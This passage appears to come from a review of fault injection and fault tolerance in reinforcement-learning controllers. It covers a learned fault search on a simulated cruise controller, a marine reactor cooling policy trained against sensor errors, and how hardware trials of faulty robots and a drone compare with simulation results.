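In fault injection, engineers introduce faults into a system to test how it responds. They usually choose the faults at random or from experience. In *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection*, Moradi, Oakes and colleagues (2020) trained a second learner to find damaging faults.

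The test used a simulated car with a conventional cruise controller, in a scene where another car cuts in ahead. The fault freezes the speed sensor at a false value. The learner chooses that value and when the fault begins. Its reward rises as the gap to the other car shrinks and as the controlled car goes faster, and falls as time passes.

| | Learned search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations until the first critical fault | 3 | 15 |
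| Critical faults in 100 simulations | 19 | 3 |

A fault counted as critical if it caused a crash or brought the car closer than the safe distance. The figures for random search are averages of only two experiments, and the number of critical faults doesn't show how varied those faults were. Moradi and colleagues also left out the time spent setting up and tuning the learner. But the result suggests that random tests can easily miss combinations of timing and size that a directed search finds quickly.

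The same method could search for the worst moment and size of an actuator fault, although this experiment didn't test that. It would still depend on a fault model, because the engineer has to choose the type of fault and the component. A search that varies only the loss of braking force will never find a brake that jams on. Moradi and colleagues warn that critical faults may exist even if the learner finds none. The faults it does find may be extremely rare, so the engineer still needs failure records to decide which ones deserve a larger margin.

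### A reactor controller with inaccurate readings

*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a policy performs when its simulator is inaccurate. If a submarine's coolant pump fails, temperature differences can keep the coolant moving, but the flow is harder to control. The paper's simplified cooling system has two loops, each with four heaters that stand in for the reactor's power. The policy receives a reward for each heater that is on and a penalty when the coolant gets too hot.

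In one run, a fault injected into a heat exchanger reduced the cooling capacity, and the policy responded by switching off more heaters. Training had varied only the starting temperature and the submarine's angle, so the fault was apparently new to the policy. The policy could respond because the fault affected temperatures it already observed.

To represent modelling errors, Montana and colleagues changed the temperature readings by up to 1 kelvin in training. They chose each change to make the policy as unsure as possible about the best action. In tests with errors of 4 kelvins, the policy kept the temperature below the limit except during an initial transient. With larger errors, the temperature exceeded the limit, but the policy's reward fell more slowly than that of a policy trained without errors.

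Montana and colleagues found that a policy trained with random errors was more cautious than one trained with damaging errors, and kept fewer heaters on near the temperature limit. So training against damaging errors doesn't always produce a more cautious policy. They suggest that the damaging errors made the policy explore more states, so it could estimate more accurately where the danger began.

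The experiment covers only a narrow kind of modelling error: wrong readings, which leave the physics unchanged. A heater that stays on after an "off" command would keep adding heat, but the study didn't test this kind of actuator fault. Both training and testing took place in simulation.

### How much of the evidence comes from hardware

Most of the evidence on learned controllers with actuator faults comes from simulation alone. Four of the studies described earlier report trials on real robots with faulty joints: one on a robot hand, one on an arm and two on legged robots. Almost all the other results come from simulated robots, vehicles, games or grids, and the proofs apply to mathematical models.

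Where a comparison is possible, policies did not do much worse under faults on hardware than in simulation. Khoshnazar and colleagues' arm, with a joint locked that had also been locked in training, succeeded in 86.7% of simulated trials and in 24 of 30 real ones, or 80%. The legged robot in *FT-WBC* stayed upright in 81% of simulated trials with a dead joint and 83% of hardware trials with a locked one. These comparisons are rough because the tasks or faults differ and the samples are small. For example, 24 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 63% to 90%.

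The gap between simulation and reality can also matter more than the fault. The ordinary policy failed on Yang and colleagues' real hand even with every joint intact, which a simulated comparison of healthy and faulty joints wouldn't have revealed.

*VTOL Failure Detection and Recovery by Utilizing Redundancy* (2022) reports 22 test flights of a fault detector on a drone with a two-metre wingspan. The detector, which compares commands with measured movement, missed two failures and raised two false alarms. That false-alarm rate is far too high for everyday use if real motor failures occur once in thousands of hours.

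Hardware trials also tend to use artificial faults. In the arm experiment, software held the joint at a fixed angle, so the mechanism was undamaged. A joint with a broken gear might slip, grind or come loose again under load, and a controller that handles the artificial fault may not detect the real one.
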